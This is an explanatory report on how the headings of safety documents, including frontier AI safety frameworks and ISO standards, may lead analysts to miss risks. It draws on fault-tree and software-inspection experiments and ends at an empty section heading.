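# How the Organizing Scheme of a Safety Framework Shapes Which Risks It Misses

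## The four ways of dividing a safety document, and what it means to miss a risk

A safety document describes how an organization finds, judges and limits the harm that a product or system could do. Its writer has to divide the subject somehow, and engineers often use the resulting headings as a worksheet, working down them and listing risks under each. Headings used this way may steer which risks the engineers think of, and so make some kinds of failure easier to overlook than others. Whether they do is an empirical question, and it is harder to answer than it looks because a risk can be missed in several ways, and for reasons unrelated to headings.

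### Four families of document

A *frontier safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The first appeared in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports that twelve companies had one by December 2025. Nine of them relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Publishing such a framework became a legal duty under California's SB 53 on January 1, 2026, according to Anthropic. By July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had reported fuller frameworks at five leading companies, though some still lacked quantitative thresholds or independent audits.

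In a *safety case*, an organization sets out its reasons and evidence for thinking that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and that they have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Engineers in the older industries maintain the argument from the start of development until they decommission the system, whereas safety cases for frontier AI have so far focused on the decision to deploy.

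The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary standards that expert committees draft by consensus. Those for AI cover vocabulary, life cycle processes and risk management. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a developer's framework usually starts from a predefined set of risks, such as cyberattack, while a risk management standard prescribes a procedure for finding risks and leaves the list to the user.

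Medical device standards, especially ISO 14971, apply that kind of procedure to a single class of product. A manufacturer who follows ISO 14971 has to trace how a hazard could harm a patient.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The core vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, a manual for people who draft standards. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, a bottle of drain cleaner is a hazard, and keeping it on a low shelf in a house with a toddler creates a hazardous situation. The harm is a burn, and the risk depends on how likely and how severe the burn would be.

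Some hazards are less tangible. The examples in ISO 14971 range from electrical energy and biological materials to incorrect information in a manual or on a display. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* says the last of these often confuses device makers, because wrong information can't hurt anyone until somebody acts on it. Much of what an AI model produces is information, so the same puzzle comes up constantly with AI.

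Other sources define these words differently. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk far more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier safety frameworks tend to leave their definition of risk implicit. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, for which Guide 51 has a separate term, "hazardous event". The rest of this report uses the Guide 51 definitions.

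ISO/IEC Guide 51 also clarifies that "safe" means protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, whereas the public often takes it to mean protected from all hazards. Whether a product counts as safe therefore depends on which hazards people recognize, and a product that meets this definition can still injure someone through a hazard that nobody recognized.

### Four organizing schemes

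An *organizing scheme* is the principle a safety document uses to divide its subject into headings. The simplest way to tell the schemes apart is to ask what puts two risks under the same heading.

A scheme by *stage* groups risks that arise in the same period of the system's life. The plainest example is ISO/IEC 8183 (2023), a standard on the life cycle of data in AI systems. A scheme by *hazard* groups risks that come from the same kind of source, as in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A scheme by *stakeholder* groups risks by the person or organization involved, but that label doesn't show whether the party causes the harm, suffers it or has to prevent it. The roles in ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a vocabulary standard, include all three. A scheme by *scenario* groups risks that are parts of one story about who does what and how it ends. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, which METR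 excerpts, consists largely of numbered stories of this kind.

| Scheme | Document | Headings |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | ISO/IEC 8183 | Idea conception; business requirements; data planning; data acquisition; data preparation; building a model; system deployment; system operation; data decommissioning; system decommissioning |
| Hazard | Google | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D and misalignment |
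| Stakeholder | ISO/IEC 22989, clause 5.19 | AI provider; AI producer; AI customer; AI partner; AI subject; relevant authorities |
| Scenario | Meta, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* | Chemical and biological outcomes: (1) known medium-impact weapons spread to less skilled actors; (2) skilled groups obtain high-impact biological weapons; (3) skilled groups develop novel ones. One or two threat scenarios stand under each outcome |

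One of the two ISO/IEC documents in the table covers data and the other covers terminology. Neither lists risks, so an analyst who borrowed their headings would have to supply the risks.

Hardly any document keeps to one scheme. Google starts with the steps of a risk management process, turns to hazards, develops specific scenarios for each hazard domain, and applies mitigations throughout a model's life cycle. ISO/IEC 22989 covers stakeholders, then life cycle stages from inception to retirement. Meta groups its scenarios by hazard before describing them. The procedure ISO/IEC recommend in Guide 51 uses nearly every scheme in turn. It starts by identifying the likely users, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then each hazard that arises at any stage from installation to disposal. Titles can also mislead. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life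 cycle processes* (2023) sounds as if it is organized by stage, but its main headings are 33 processes. Risk management is one of them, and several, such as quality management, belong to no particular stage.

The claim about missed risks therefore has to be about a document's *dominant* scheme, the one whose headings its obligations are attached to. Google attaches its thresholds to hazard domains, while Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would uniquely enable one of Meta's threat scenarios. The two frameworks therefore have different dominant schemes, even though both cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. A document that divides its obligations about equally between two schemes is poor evidence for or against the claim.

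### Three ways to miss a risk

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that ranks incoming patients by urgency, and reviews its risks with the developer before switching it on. After some months without incident, the nurses stop checking the tool's rankings. The review could have missed this danger in three ways.

Perhaps nobody thought of the danger. Or perhaps a nurse raised it and someone recorded it in the minutes, but it went no further because the developer's headings covered model errors and the hospital's covered staffing levels. In that case the danger had no *risk owner*, which ISO defines as a person or entity with "accountability and authority to manage a risk". IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*, an entry in the drilling industry's glossary, reproduces this definition. Finally, the danger may have been listed and given an owner, but marked "very unlikely", so it received no money or attention.

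Risk researchers have made similar distinctions. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, sorts surprising extreme events into those that nobody knew about, those that others knew about but the analyst did not, and those that the analyst judged too improbable to happen. This section treats the first two as the same kind of miss, in which nobody on the review thinks of the risk. The difference between them still matters, because a good heading might send the analyst to someone who knows about the risk, but only if such a person exists. The third is underweighting. Aven has no category for the risk without an owner. Offshore Norge's *Black swans*, a Norwegian oil industry report to which he contributed, comes a little closer to one by including events that people "had ignored".

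These failures leave different traces, so a study of one is weak evidence about the others. An experimenter can count the risks that analysts name. An auditor can check for blanks in the risk register, which Bengio and colleagues say should record the owner and mitigation plan for every risk. Underweighting is the hardest to establish because it requires a better probability estimate to compare with the one on the list.

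### Leaving a risk out on purpose

A safety document's scope determines which risks its writers mean to cover, and its scheme arranges those risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) acknowledges that military uses of frontier AI bring safety and security risks and calls them an important part of the field, but it limits its own study to non-military settings. Google similarly restricts its framework to severe risks from high-impact capabilities and leaves other risks to its wider responsibility practices. Both exclusions are deliberate. One may think them unwise, but changing the headings would not bring the excluded risks back.

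Selection criteria are harder to classify. Ziosi and colleagues report that OpenAI includes a risk in its framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and that Meta's criteria are similar. A harm that builds up over years and that people could still reverse fails the last condition, however the headings are arranged. Under OpenAI's criteria, a harm that nobody can yet measure also fails the second. The criteria exclude such risks without anyone having to name them, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company considered and rejected them or never thought of them. A fair comparison of two schemes has to count only the risks that both documents were meant to cover.

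### Emergent and cross-stage risks

Safety frameworks are most often suspected of missing two types of risk. An *emergent risk* arises from interactions between parts, systems or people, and nobody can see it by examining any of them alone. For example, a landlord fits a self-closing fire door, and a tenant lays a thick carpet. Both are good products, but the carpet stops the door just short of its latch, where it will not hold back smoke. Inspecting the door in the workshop or the carpet in the shop would not have revealed the problem. The hospital's unchecked rankings are also an emergent risk, because the tool may pass every test on its own and the nurses were careful before it came.

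A *cross-stage risk* has its cause in one stage of a system's life and its harm in another. For example, a plumber cracks a pipe joint while a house is being built, and the ceiling collapses eight years later. This risk is not emergent, because anyone who inspected the joint could have seen the crack. In an AI case familiar to engineers, a team gathers training data, conditions change, and the model makes mistakes in operation on cases unlike those in its training data. ISO/IEC describe the need to retrain on more representative data as a typical feature of AI life cycles. Some risks are both cross-stage and emergent.

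A scheme by stage gives the cracked joint two possible headings, construction and occupation. The risk might be missed because the people responsible for each stage can assume that the others have covered it, but having two headings also gives people two chances to think of it. The layout alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

### The claim as an interaction

P(find | t, s) is the chance that analysts find a risk of type *t* when they work under scheme *s*, with the analysts, the time and the system held equal. "Find" here means that they name the risk. For the other two senses of missing a risk, "find" means that they give it an owner or give it adequate weight.

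*Systematic neglect* is then a pattern across at least two types and two schemes. A change from scheme *s*′ to scheme *s* lowers the chance for one type and does not lower it for another:

P(find | t₁, s) < P(find | t₁, s′), while P(find | t₂, s) ≥ P(find | t₂, s′).

Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the scheme depends on the type of risk. The invented figures below compare it with the possibility that one scheme is worse regardless of the type of risk.

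| Type of risk | Worse at everything: by stage | Worse at everything: by scenario | Systematic neglect: by stage | Systematic neglect: by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one stage | 60% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Cross-stage | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

In the left-hand pair of columns, when a team switches from scenarios to stages, the share of risks it finds falls by 20 percentage points for both types. Stage headings work worse there in general, not just for cross-stage risks. In the right-hand pair, the same switch gains 20 points on risks within one stage and loses 20 on cross-stage risks, an interaction of 40 points. If the system contains equal numbers of each type, both schemes in that pair find half of all the risks, so a study that counted only the total would show no difference between them.

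Cross-stage risks are also harder to find than the others in every column of the table, and the difficulty comes from the risks themselves. A stage-based review that missed a cross-stage failure is not evidence of systematic neglect until someone shows that comparable analysts using another scheme would have been more likely to catch it. Accident reports seldom contain that comparison, because the organization reviewed its system only under the scheme it had.

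Very easy risks cause the opposite problem. If one type is so obvious that every analyst names it under any headings, its chance of being found stays near 100% even under a scheme that is worse all round, and the results will look like an interaction. To rule this out, an experimenter needs types of risk that analysts sometimes find and sometimes miss under both schemes, and enough analysts working separately to estimate four probabilities.

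## Experiments on whether structure changes what people notice

The argument that a document's scheme leads people to miss certain risks has four premises:

1. A heading draws attention to the risks that belong under it.
2. Risks with no heading get less attention as a result.
3. People don't make up for this, even with a reminder that the list is incomplete.
4. Different schemes leave different risks without a heading.

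The second premise has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, a risk with no heading gets less attention than it would if it had one, which more or less follows from the first premise. On the strong reading, it gets less attention than it would if the analysts had no headings, because working through the headings takes time and thought that would otherwise have gone to that risk. The weak reading is enough to make two schemes differ in what their users miss, but only the strong reading implies that headings do harm.

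Psychologists have mostly tested the third premise, using a diagram of what can go wrong when someone starts a car. Software engineers have tested the first two by giving reviewers different instructions for finding faults in a document. The evidence on the fourth is limited.

### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into possible causes, which branch into causes of their own. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people judge such a tree when some of its branches are missing. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. Its six main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. These branched into specific causes, such as leaving the lights on with the motor off. A seventh branch was labeled "all other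 problems".

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the wording of the task and the main results. College students estimated how many of every 100 delays from starting failure came from each branch of the tree. One group of 93 saw the full tree. A second group of 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third group of 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone read that the tree had an "all other problems" branch because the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

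Cars can still fail in ways a diagram leaves out, so students who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have moved the whole share of those branches into "all other problems". The full-tree group gave 19.5 points to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to "all other problems", for a total of 46.8. The second group should therefore have given about 46.8 points to "all other problems", but it gave only 14.0.

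That shortfall is *pruning bias*, the tendency to give too little weight to causes that are missing from a list, even when the list has an "all other" entry. One way to gauge its size is to calculate what a student who completely forgot the missing branches would answer. That student would keep the remaining categories in the same proportions and scale them up to total 100. Those categories total 61.1 points in the full tree, so "all other problems" would get 7.8 ÷ 61.1, or 12.8%.

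| Branch | Full tree | Pruned tree: full correction | Pruned tree: complete forgetting | Pruned tree: actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 26.4 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 30.9 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | – | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | – | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | – | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 46.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 |

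The actual answers are very close to what complete forgetting would produce. The students made up about one of the 34 points between forgetting everything (12.8) and correcting fully (46.8), or 4%. The third group did somewhat better, giving "all other problems" 22.7 points. Complete forgetting implies 16.7 points for that group and full correction 61.1, so they made up about 14% of the difference.

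In a follow-up, Slovic and colleagues replicated the effect and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failure from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. This second finding is arguably more worrying for safety work. If the same happens with safety documents, an incomplete set of headings could make a system look safer overall, as well as distorting the balance between its risks.

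The psychologists also gave the task to professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen of them saw the full tree, and their answers implied that "all other problems" should get 44.1 points on the first pruned tree. The 16 mechanics who saw that tree gave it 21.5. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh. If the mechanics had forgotten the missing branches completely, they would have given it 9.7 points, so they closed about a third of the gap between 9.7 and 44.1. Students looking at the same branches closed 4% of theirs. With groups this small, some of that difference may be luck.

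People might produce this pattern without forgetting anything, by starting from equal shares and adjusting too little. Someone who knew nothing about cars might give each of seven categories a seventh of the points, which would put 57 points on the three missing branches and "all other problems" combined. Given only four categories, the same person would give "all other problems" 25 points, a gap of 32. The students' gaps were 33 and 38, so equal shares could not explain all of the bias even if the students had ignored everything they knew about cars. They clearly used some of that knowledge, since the full-tree group gave the battery five times as many points as mischief.

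Equal shares may still explain part of the bias, and would help explain why people thought a branch was more important when Fischhoff and colleagues presented it as two separate branches. Nothing was missing from the tree in this case, so the result suggests that how finely a scheme divides a subject can affect how much weight people give each part. Google's framework puts machine learning R&D and misalignment under one heading. If the result also applies to safety frameworks, readers would give the two together more weight under separate headings.

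These answers are all estimates of how common something is, so they are good evidence about underweighting but only indirect evidence about whether people think of a risk at all. For example, a mechanic who underestimates how common "all other problems" are would presumably still check the starter motor.

### Why "all other problems" gets too little weight

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the bias. The first was availability. People judge how common something is partly by what comes to mind, and the words "all other problems" may not bring any specific problem to mind. The second was ambiguity, which arises when a cause could fit under more than one heading. The third was credibility. A reader might assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes, and infer that any missing cause must be rare. On this explanation,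 the bias would be a fairly reasonable inference from the list rather than a sign of inattention.

To separate the effects of credibility, availability and ambiguity, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, recorded which causes people could generate, and looked at how people sorted causes into categories. They identified availability as a broad threat to estimates of this kind. Ambiguity added to the bias wherever the designer of a tree could not eliminate it. Subjects had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the bias. This supports the third premise but leaves some doubt about official documents, because an international standard carries far more authority than a diagram in an experiment, and its readers may be more willing to assume it is complete.

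Given the ambiguity result, some of the shortfall calculated above probably comes from people misfiling problems under other branches, not forgetting them. The car tree itself lists cold weather as a cause of both a weak battery and oil that is too thick. Similarly, someone who sees a tree with no battery branch might count a dead battery as a problem with the starting system. That person has given the dead battery some weight, but "all other problems" still falls short of its target. Misfiling can still do damage in a safety review, since the risk may be assigned to an owner who can do nothing about it.

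If availability is the main cause, making people think of more causes before they judge should reduce pruning bias. Dubé-Rioux and Russo reported in 1988 that managers also showed the bias, and that it shrank when the managers generated more causes. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) found that the same exercise can backfire. People who had to generate more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a *smaller* share than people who had to generate fewer. They found the task harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that such problems were rare.

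The two results are compatible if participants' knowledge explains the difference. In further experiments, Ofir found that people who knew little about a subject relied on how easy it felt to recall causes, while people who knew more relied on the causes they recalled. Those with more knowledge were also more accurate on a pruned tree, though they still didn't fully correct for the missing branches. Managers who know their business therefore treat extra causes as extra evidence. But the engineers at the company that developed the hospital's triage tool understand the model well and have never worked on a ward. If asked for ten ways nurses might come to misuse the rankings, they may struggle after three and conclude there isn't much to worry about.

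### Searching a specification for faults

In the fault tree studies, people mostly judged causes that someone else had listed. Research on software inspection more directly examines what people find. In an inspection, reviewers read a document such as a requirements specification, which describes what a program must do, and look for mistakes before anyone builds on it.

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three ways of searching software requirements for faults, using 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications equipment maker, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. Both groups worked in teams of three on the same two specifications. One, for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator, had 42 known faults in 24 pages. The other, for a car's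 cruise control, had 26 in 31 pages. The faults were either already in the original documents or accidental errors the researchers made while adapting them. Reviewers had two hours to search alone, then each team met for up to two more hours to compile a joint list.

Every reviewer received a fault classification with eight headings. Four covered omissions, such as a missing function or interface, and four covered faults in what was written, such as ambiguous or inconsistent information. Reviewers using the *ad hoc* method got no further help. *Checklist* reviewers also got detailed questions based on this classification, such as whether the specification defined all interfaces clearly. In the third method, each team member followed different instructions for finding one class of fault: mismatched data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

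The researchers called these instructions "scenarios", but unlike Meta's threat scenarios, they are search procedures with no story in them. The results are therefore not evidence about the errors people make when they judge how likely a story is.

The table gives the average share of known faults that teams found.

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
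|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Search procedures ("scenarios") | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Compared with the other two methods combined, the search procedures raised the detection rate across both documents from 35% to 51% among students and from 21% to 38% among professionals. The checklist did not help either group, and among professionals it did significantly worse than the ad hoc method.

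This result is some evidence against the first premise. The checklist gave reviewers more detailed prompts under the same headings, but they found no more faults than reviewers who had only the headings. The procedures did help, but unlike the checklist, they also explained how to look for faults, gave each reviewer a narrower job, and coordinated the jobs within a team. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. It also doesn't compare headings with no headings, because even the ad hoc reviewers had the eight categories.

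On the strong reading of the second premise, a narrow instruction uses up attention, so reviewers looking for mismatched data types should miss more of everything else. Porter, Votta and Basili found no sign of this. Students with a search procedure were better than the others at finding the faults it was for, and no worse at finding the rest. The detection rates support the same conclusion. Porter and Votta estimated that their three procedures together addressed about half of the faults that the checklist covered, yet one student team found 74% of all the known faults in the water-level specification. Unless the procedures covered that document unusually well, the team must have found many faults that none of its members had been told to look for.

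"No worse" here means that the researchers could not detect a drop, and an experiment of this size could miss a modest one. Two hours may also have given reviewers enough time to follow the procedure and then read on, whereas a team with hundreds of pages to review might have to choose between the two.

The student result does fit the definition of systematic neglect, but oddly, the neglect comes from the general scheme. Switching from search procedures to a checklist lowers the chance of finding the targeted faults and leaves the chance of finding the others about the same. This is what one would expect if the weak reading of the second premise is true and the strong reading is false. The practical worry would then be more that a broad heading doesn't get people to look properly at anything than that a specific heading stops them from noticing everything else.

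A risk can also go unrecorded after someone notices it, as happened in the team meetings under all three methods. In the professionals' meetings, teams found new faults amounting to 5.0% of the total but left out 6.7% that a member had already found. For students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked a reviewer out of a fault, or that the reviewer forgot it or could not reconstruct it.

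### How well the inspection results replicate

The experiment with professionals was small. Its eighteen participants formed six teams and carried out twelve inspections, so each of the professionals' averages in the table above comes from two inspections. The design may also be biased. Teams that began with a search procedure had to keep using one in the second round, because the researchers did not want the procedure to influence how those teams used the other methods. Porter and Votta acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the teams that used only search procedures were simply more able.

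Other researchers have had mixed results. In 1997, Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio used the original materials in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* and found no evidence that the procedures improved performance, but they confirmed that meetings add nothing to the detection rate. *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection in UML Design*, by Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999), describes another student experiment that favoured the procedures and one that did not. The researchers who ran the unsuccessful experiments noted that their students lacked experience of the subject and had too much to learn at once. This explanation is plausible, but it is also an easy one to give after a disappointing result.

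Hays pooled five of these experiments in a meta-analysis and found a statistically significant advantage for the procedures. However, Laitenberger and colleagues report that the estimated standard deviation of the effect was quite large. Most likely, the procedures help some reviewers in some settings, and the 16-point gain among students is a poor guide to what another organization should expect.

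An experiment by Cheng and Jeffery, which Laitenberger and colleagues also describe, used procedures organized by parts of the software, such as inputs, files and outputs, instead of by type of fault. On average, students who used these procedures found fewer faults than students who read ad hoc. The researchers thought that differences in experience had distorted this result. If it were sound, it would suggest that how the work is divided matters a great deal.

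### Reading as a user, a designer or a tester

Perspective-based reading divides an inspection by stakeholder. Each reviewer reads the document as one of the people who will depend on it, such as a tester, developer or user, and does some of the work that person would do with it. In 1996 Basili, Green and colleagues tested the method on requirements documents, assuming that several perspectives together would cover more. In an experiment at NASA, individual reviewers who used the method found more defects in some documents than those who used NASA's own technique, and simulated teams using it also did better.

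Laitenberger and colleagues compared the method with checklists in an experiment in which 18 practitioners inspected design diagrams. Teams that read from different perspectives found 58% of the defects on average, 41% more than the checklist teams, and spent 58% less time on each defect. An earlier study led by Laitenberger found a similar advantage when 60 professional developers inspected program code. Laitenberger's explanation was that the perspectives focus reviewers on different subsets of the defects, so someone is more likely to find each one.

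If that explanation is right, it supports the fourth premise, because people with different roles in mind would be noticing different things. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, tested this explanation directly. They assigned 30 graduate students to read requirements as a user, a designer or a tester, ten in each role. Each role had its own modelling task. The "users", for example, worked out how someone would use the system. The researchers found no significant difference between the roles in how many defects the students found or in which ones.

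So the task may affect what people notice much more than the viewpoint does. Anyone who has to build a model from a specification must read it closely, and will probably find gaps in it whichever model they build. Professionals may differ from students, since a working tester has years of habits that a student can't adopt in an afternoon. This could explain why the two sets of results disagree, but nobody has settled the question.

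Either possibility limits what these experiments imply for documents with stakeholder headings. An analyst can use a list such as the one in ISO/IEC 22989, which includes AI providers, customers and subjects, without spending an hour doing a customer's work. Writing risks beside each name on the list is closer to the checklist method, which performed worst in most of the comparisons above.

### From known faults to unknown hazards

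Many hazards, unlike car failures and specification faults, are not yet known to anyone. In the fault tree experiments, the missing causes were familiar ones that a word like "ignition" would bring to mind. Pruning bias is therefore a failure to remember, or allow for, things that people could have named with a little help. No prompt could remind people of a hazard nobody has thought of. A heading could help them find one only by starting a new search, and the inspection experiments are better evidence on that.

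But those experiments measured detection against a list of faults that the researchers had identified, so a detection rate of 51% means 51% of the 42 or 26 faults on that list. A method that was unusually good at exposing new kinds of problems would score no higher for it unless the researchers recognized those problems as faults and added them to the list. Laitenberger and colleagues argue that checklists are weakest at exposing such problems, because organizations tend to write checklists from records of past defects. Inspectors therefore pay no attention to types of defect that nobody has detected before, and may miss whole classes of them. The argument is persuasive, but the detection rates can't confirm it.

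The closest match to an unknown hazard is probably a fault of omission, where the specification lacks something it needs. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviewed psychology research to see how far assessors of safety-critical systems should trust experts. He suggests that experts are fairly good at finding errors because they have learned to recognize the cues. An omission leaves few cues. An expert who judges that a fault tree is complete is probably relying on experience of complete and incomplete trees for similar problems. Yet many safety arguments depend on an exhaustive list of the ways a system could fail, as Strigini points out.

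This makes the mechanics' relatively good performance less reassuring. They had spent 15 years working on cars that would not start, and in each case they could eventually learn the reason. Strigini treats such exposure to many problems and their correct solutions as a condition of expertise. Analysts of a new technology have seen few accidents and have had little feedback on their earlier lists, so in this respect they may be closer to the students.

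Experiments that test whole methods of hazard analysis against each other come closer to real safety work. Some compare failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the ways each component can fail, with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from who or what controls what. The analysts have to look beyond the text of a document, whereas reviewers in Porter and Votta's experiment recorded the page and line number of every fault they found. A reviewer could not give a line number for the danger that nurses will stop checking a triage tool's rankings, because the tool's specification might be correct on every line.

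## Documents organized by type of hazard

In the experiments on fault trees and inspections, headings only prompted people to think of hazards. In most frontier safety frameworks, headings also determine what the company has to do, because the capability thresholds are attached to them. Employees may still think of a danger that has no heading, but they have no threshold to cite for it.

### From heading to safeguard

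Google and OpenAI each pick a domain of harm, set a capability threshold in it, test their models against that threshold, and require safeguards once a model reaches it. The table shows these four steps for cyberattacks in version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Step | Google | OpenAI ("High" level) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Models that help someone develop, prepare or carry out a cyberattack | Models that help develop tools and run operations for cyberdefense and cyberoffense |
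| Threshold | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them from end to end against reasonably hardened targets |
| Evaluation | "Early warning" tests, with an alert set slightly below the threshold | Automated tests, followed by expert studies where needed |
| Safeguard | Stronger security for the model's weights; a safety case and internal approval before external release | Stronger security; protection against misuse before external release; protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use |

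*Uplift* means extra help, which Google measures against a world without generative AI. *Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model. *Misalignment* means a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

Google sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defining each threshold as the smallest set of abilities the model would need. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google accepts the risk of developing and releasing it, on the grounds that it should lack the abilities to contribute much to any of these scenarios. That is reasonable for the scenarios Google has identified, but it gives no grounds for confidence about others.

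OpenAI sets two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*, in each of three domains it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A *High* model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm and needs safeguards before deployment. A *Critical* model opens up a route with no ready precedent and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still uses the same three categories.

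The safeguards depend on the heading, so it can matter a lot which heading an ability comes under. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Under OpenAI's table of thresholds, a model that is brilliant at AI research but mediocre at hacking would need only tighter security when it reached the High level for self-improvement. A separate table does list a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for any model that is High in any category. The gap has probably made little difference so far. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its first externally released model at the High level for self-improvement was also Critical for cybersecurity.

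OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a second hazard list, which only partly matches the one in the Preparedness Framework. The company wrote the document to satisfy California law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its headings are cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

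### Five tests for getting on the list

A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that passes all five of OpenAI's tests.

A risk is *plausible* only if there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. This requirement excludes idle speculation, but it also excludes any hazard whose mechanism nobody has worked out yet. Emergent risks are especially likely to be excluded, because the pathway may run through several companies and their customers, none of whom can see all of it.

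To be *measurable*, a risk needs a capability evaluation that closely tracks the potential for harm. Many harms depend less on what a model can do than on the people around it, such as nurses who stop checking a triage tool. Nuclear weapons seem to have failed this test for a different reason. OpenAI stopped tracking them in 2025 because, it said, nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. This secrecy makes the risk harder to measure but doesn't lower it, unlike the physical barriers OpenAI also mentioned, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material.

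OpenAI counts a harm as *severe* only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most harm people are likely to encounter from AI falls well short of that. OpenAI deals with lesser harms in other parts of its safety work, so the limited scope is deliberate.

An outcome is *net new* only if people could not bring it about with existing tools, such as those of 2021. A familiar crime that AI makes slightly more common would not qualify, but OpenAI does count an outcome as new even if only its scale, its cost or the type of attacker is new. Using a fixed date is sensible because, if OpenAI compared each model with last year's models, each might add too little to count even if their combined effect was large.

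Finally, the harm has to be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it as soon as the outcome occurs or that no feasible remedy exists. Slow harms fail this test for as long as they are easy to fix, even if they later become irreversible. For example, junior doctors who rely on AI for diagnosis may never learn to do it themselves. Hospitals could fix this with extra training in the first few years, but after thirty years they may have nobody left who can teach it.

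Persuasion is the clearest example of a risk that the criteria removed. OpenAI stopped tracking it in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems need society-level solutions. The company mentioned its definition of severe harm but did not say exactly which criteria persuasion fails. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, and that its change log was incomplete.

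A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation". It sets out three tiers of risk for each of the other headings but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits these risks better than testing beforehand. That may well be right, because an influence campaign depends on who is sending what to whom, and laboratory tests on a single model would miss most of that. But without a tier, there is no agreed point at which manipulation should trigger stronger safeguards. Google does have a threshold for manipulation, which it also calls exploratory.

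### Hazards with no heading

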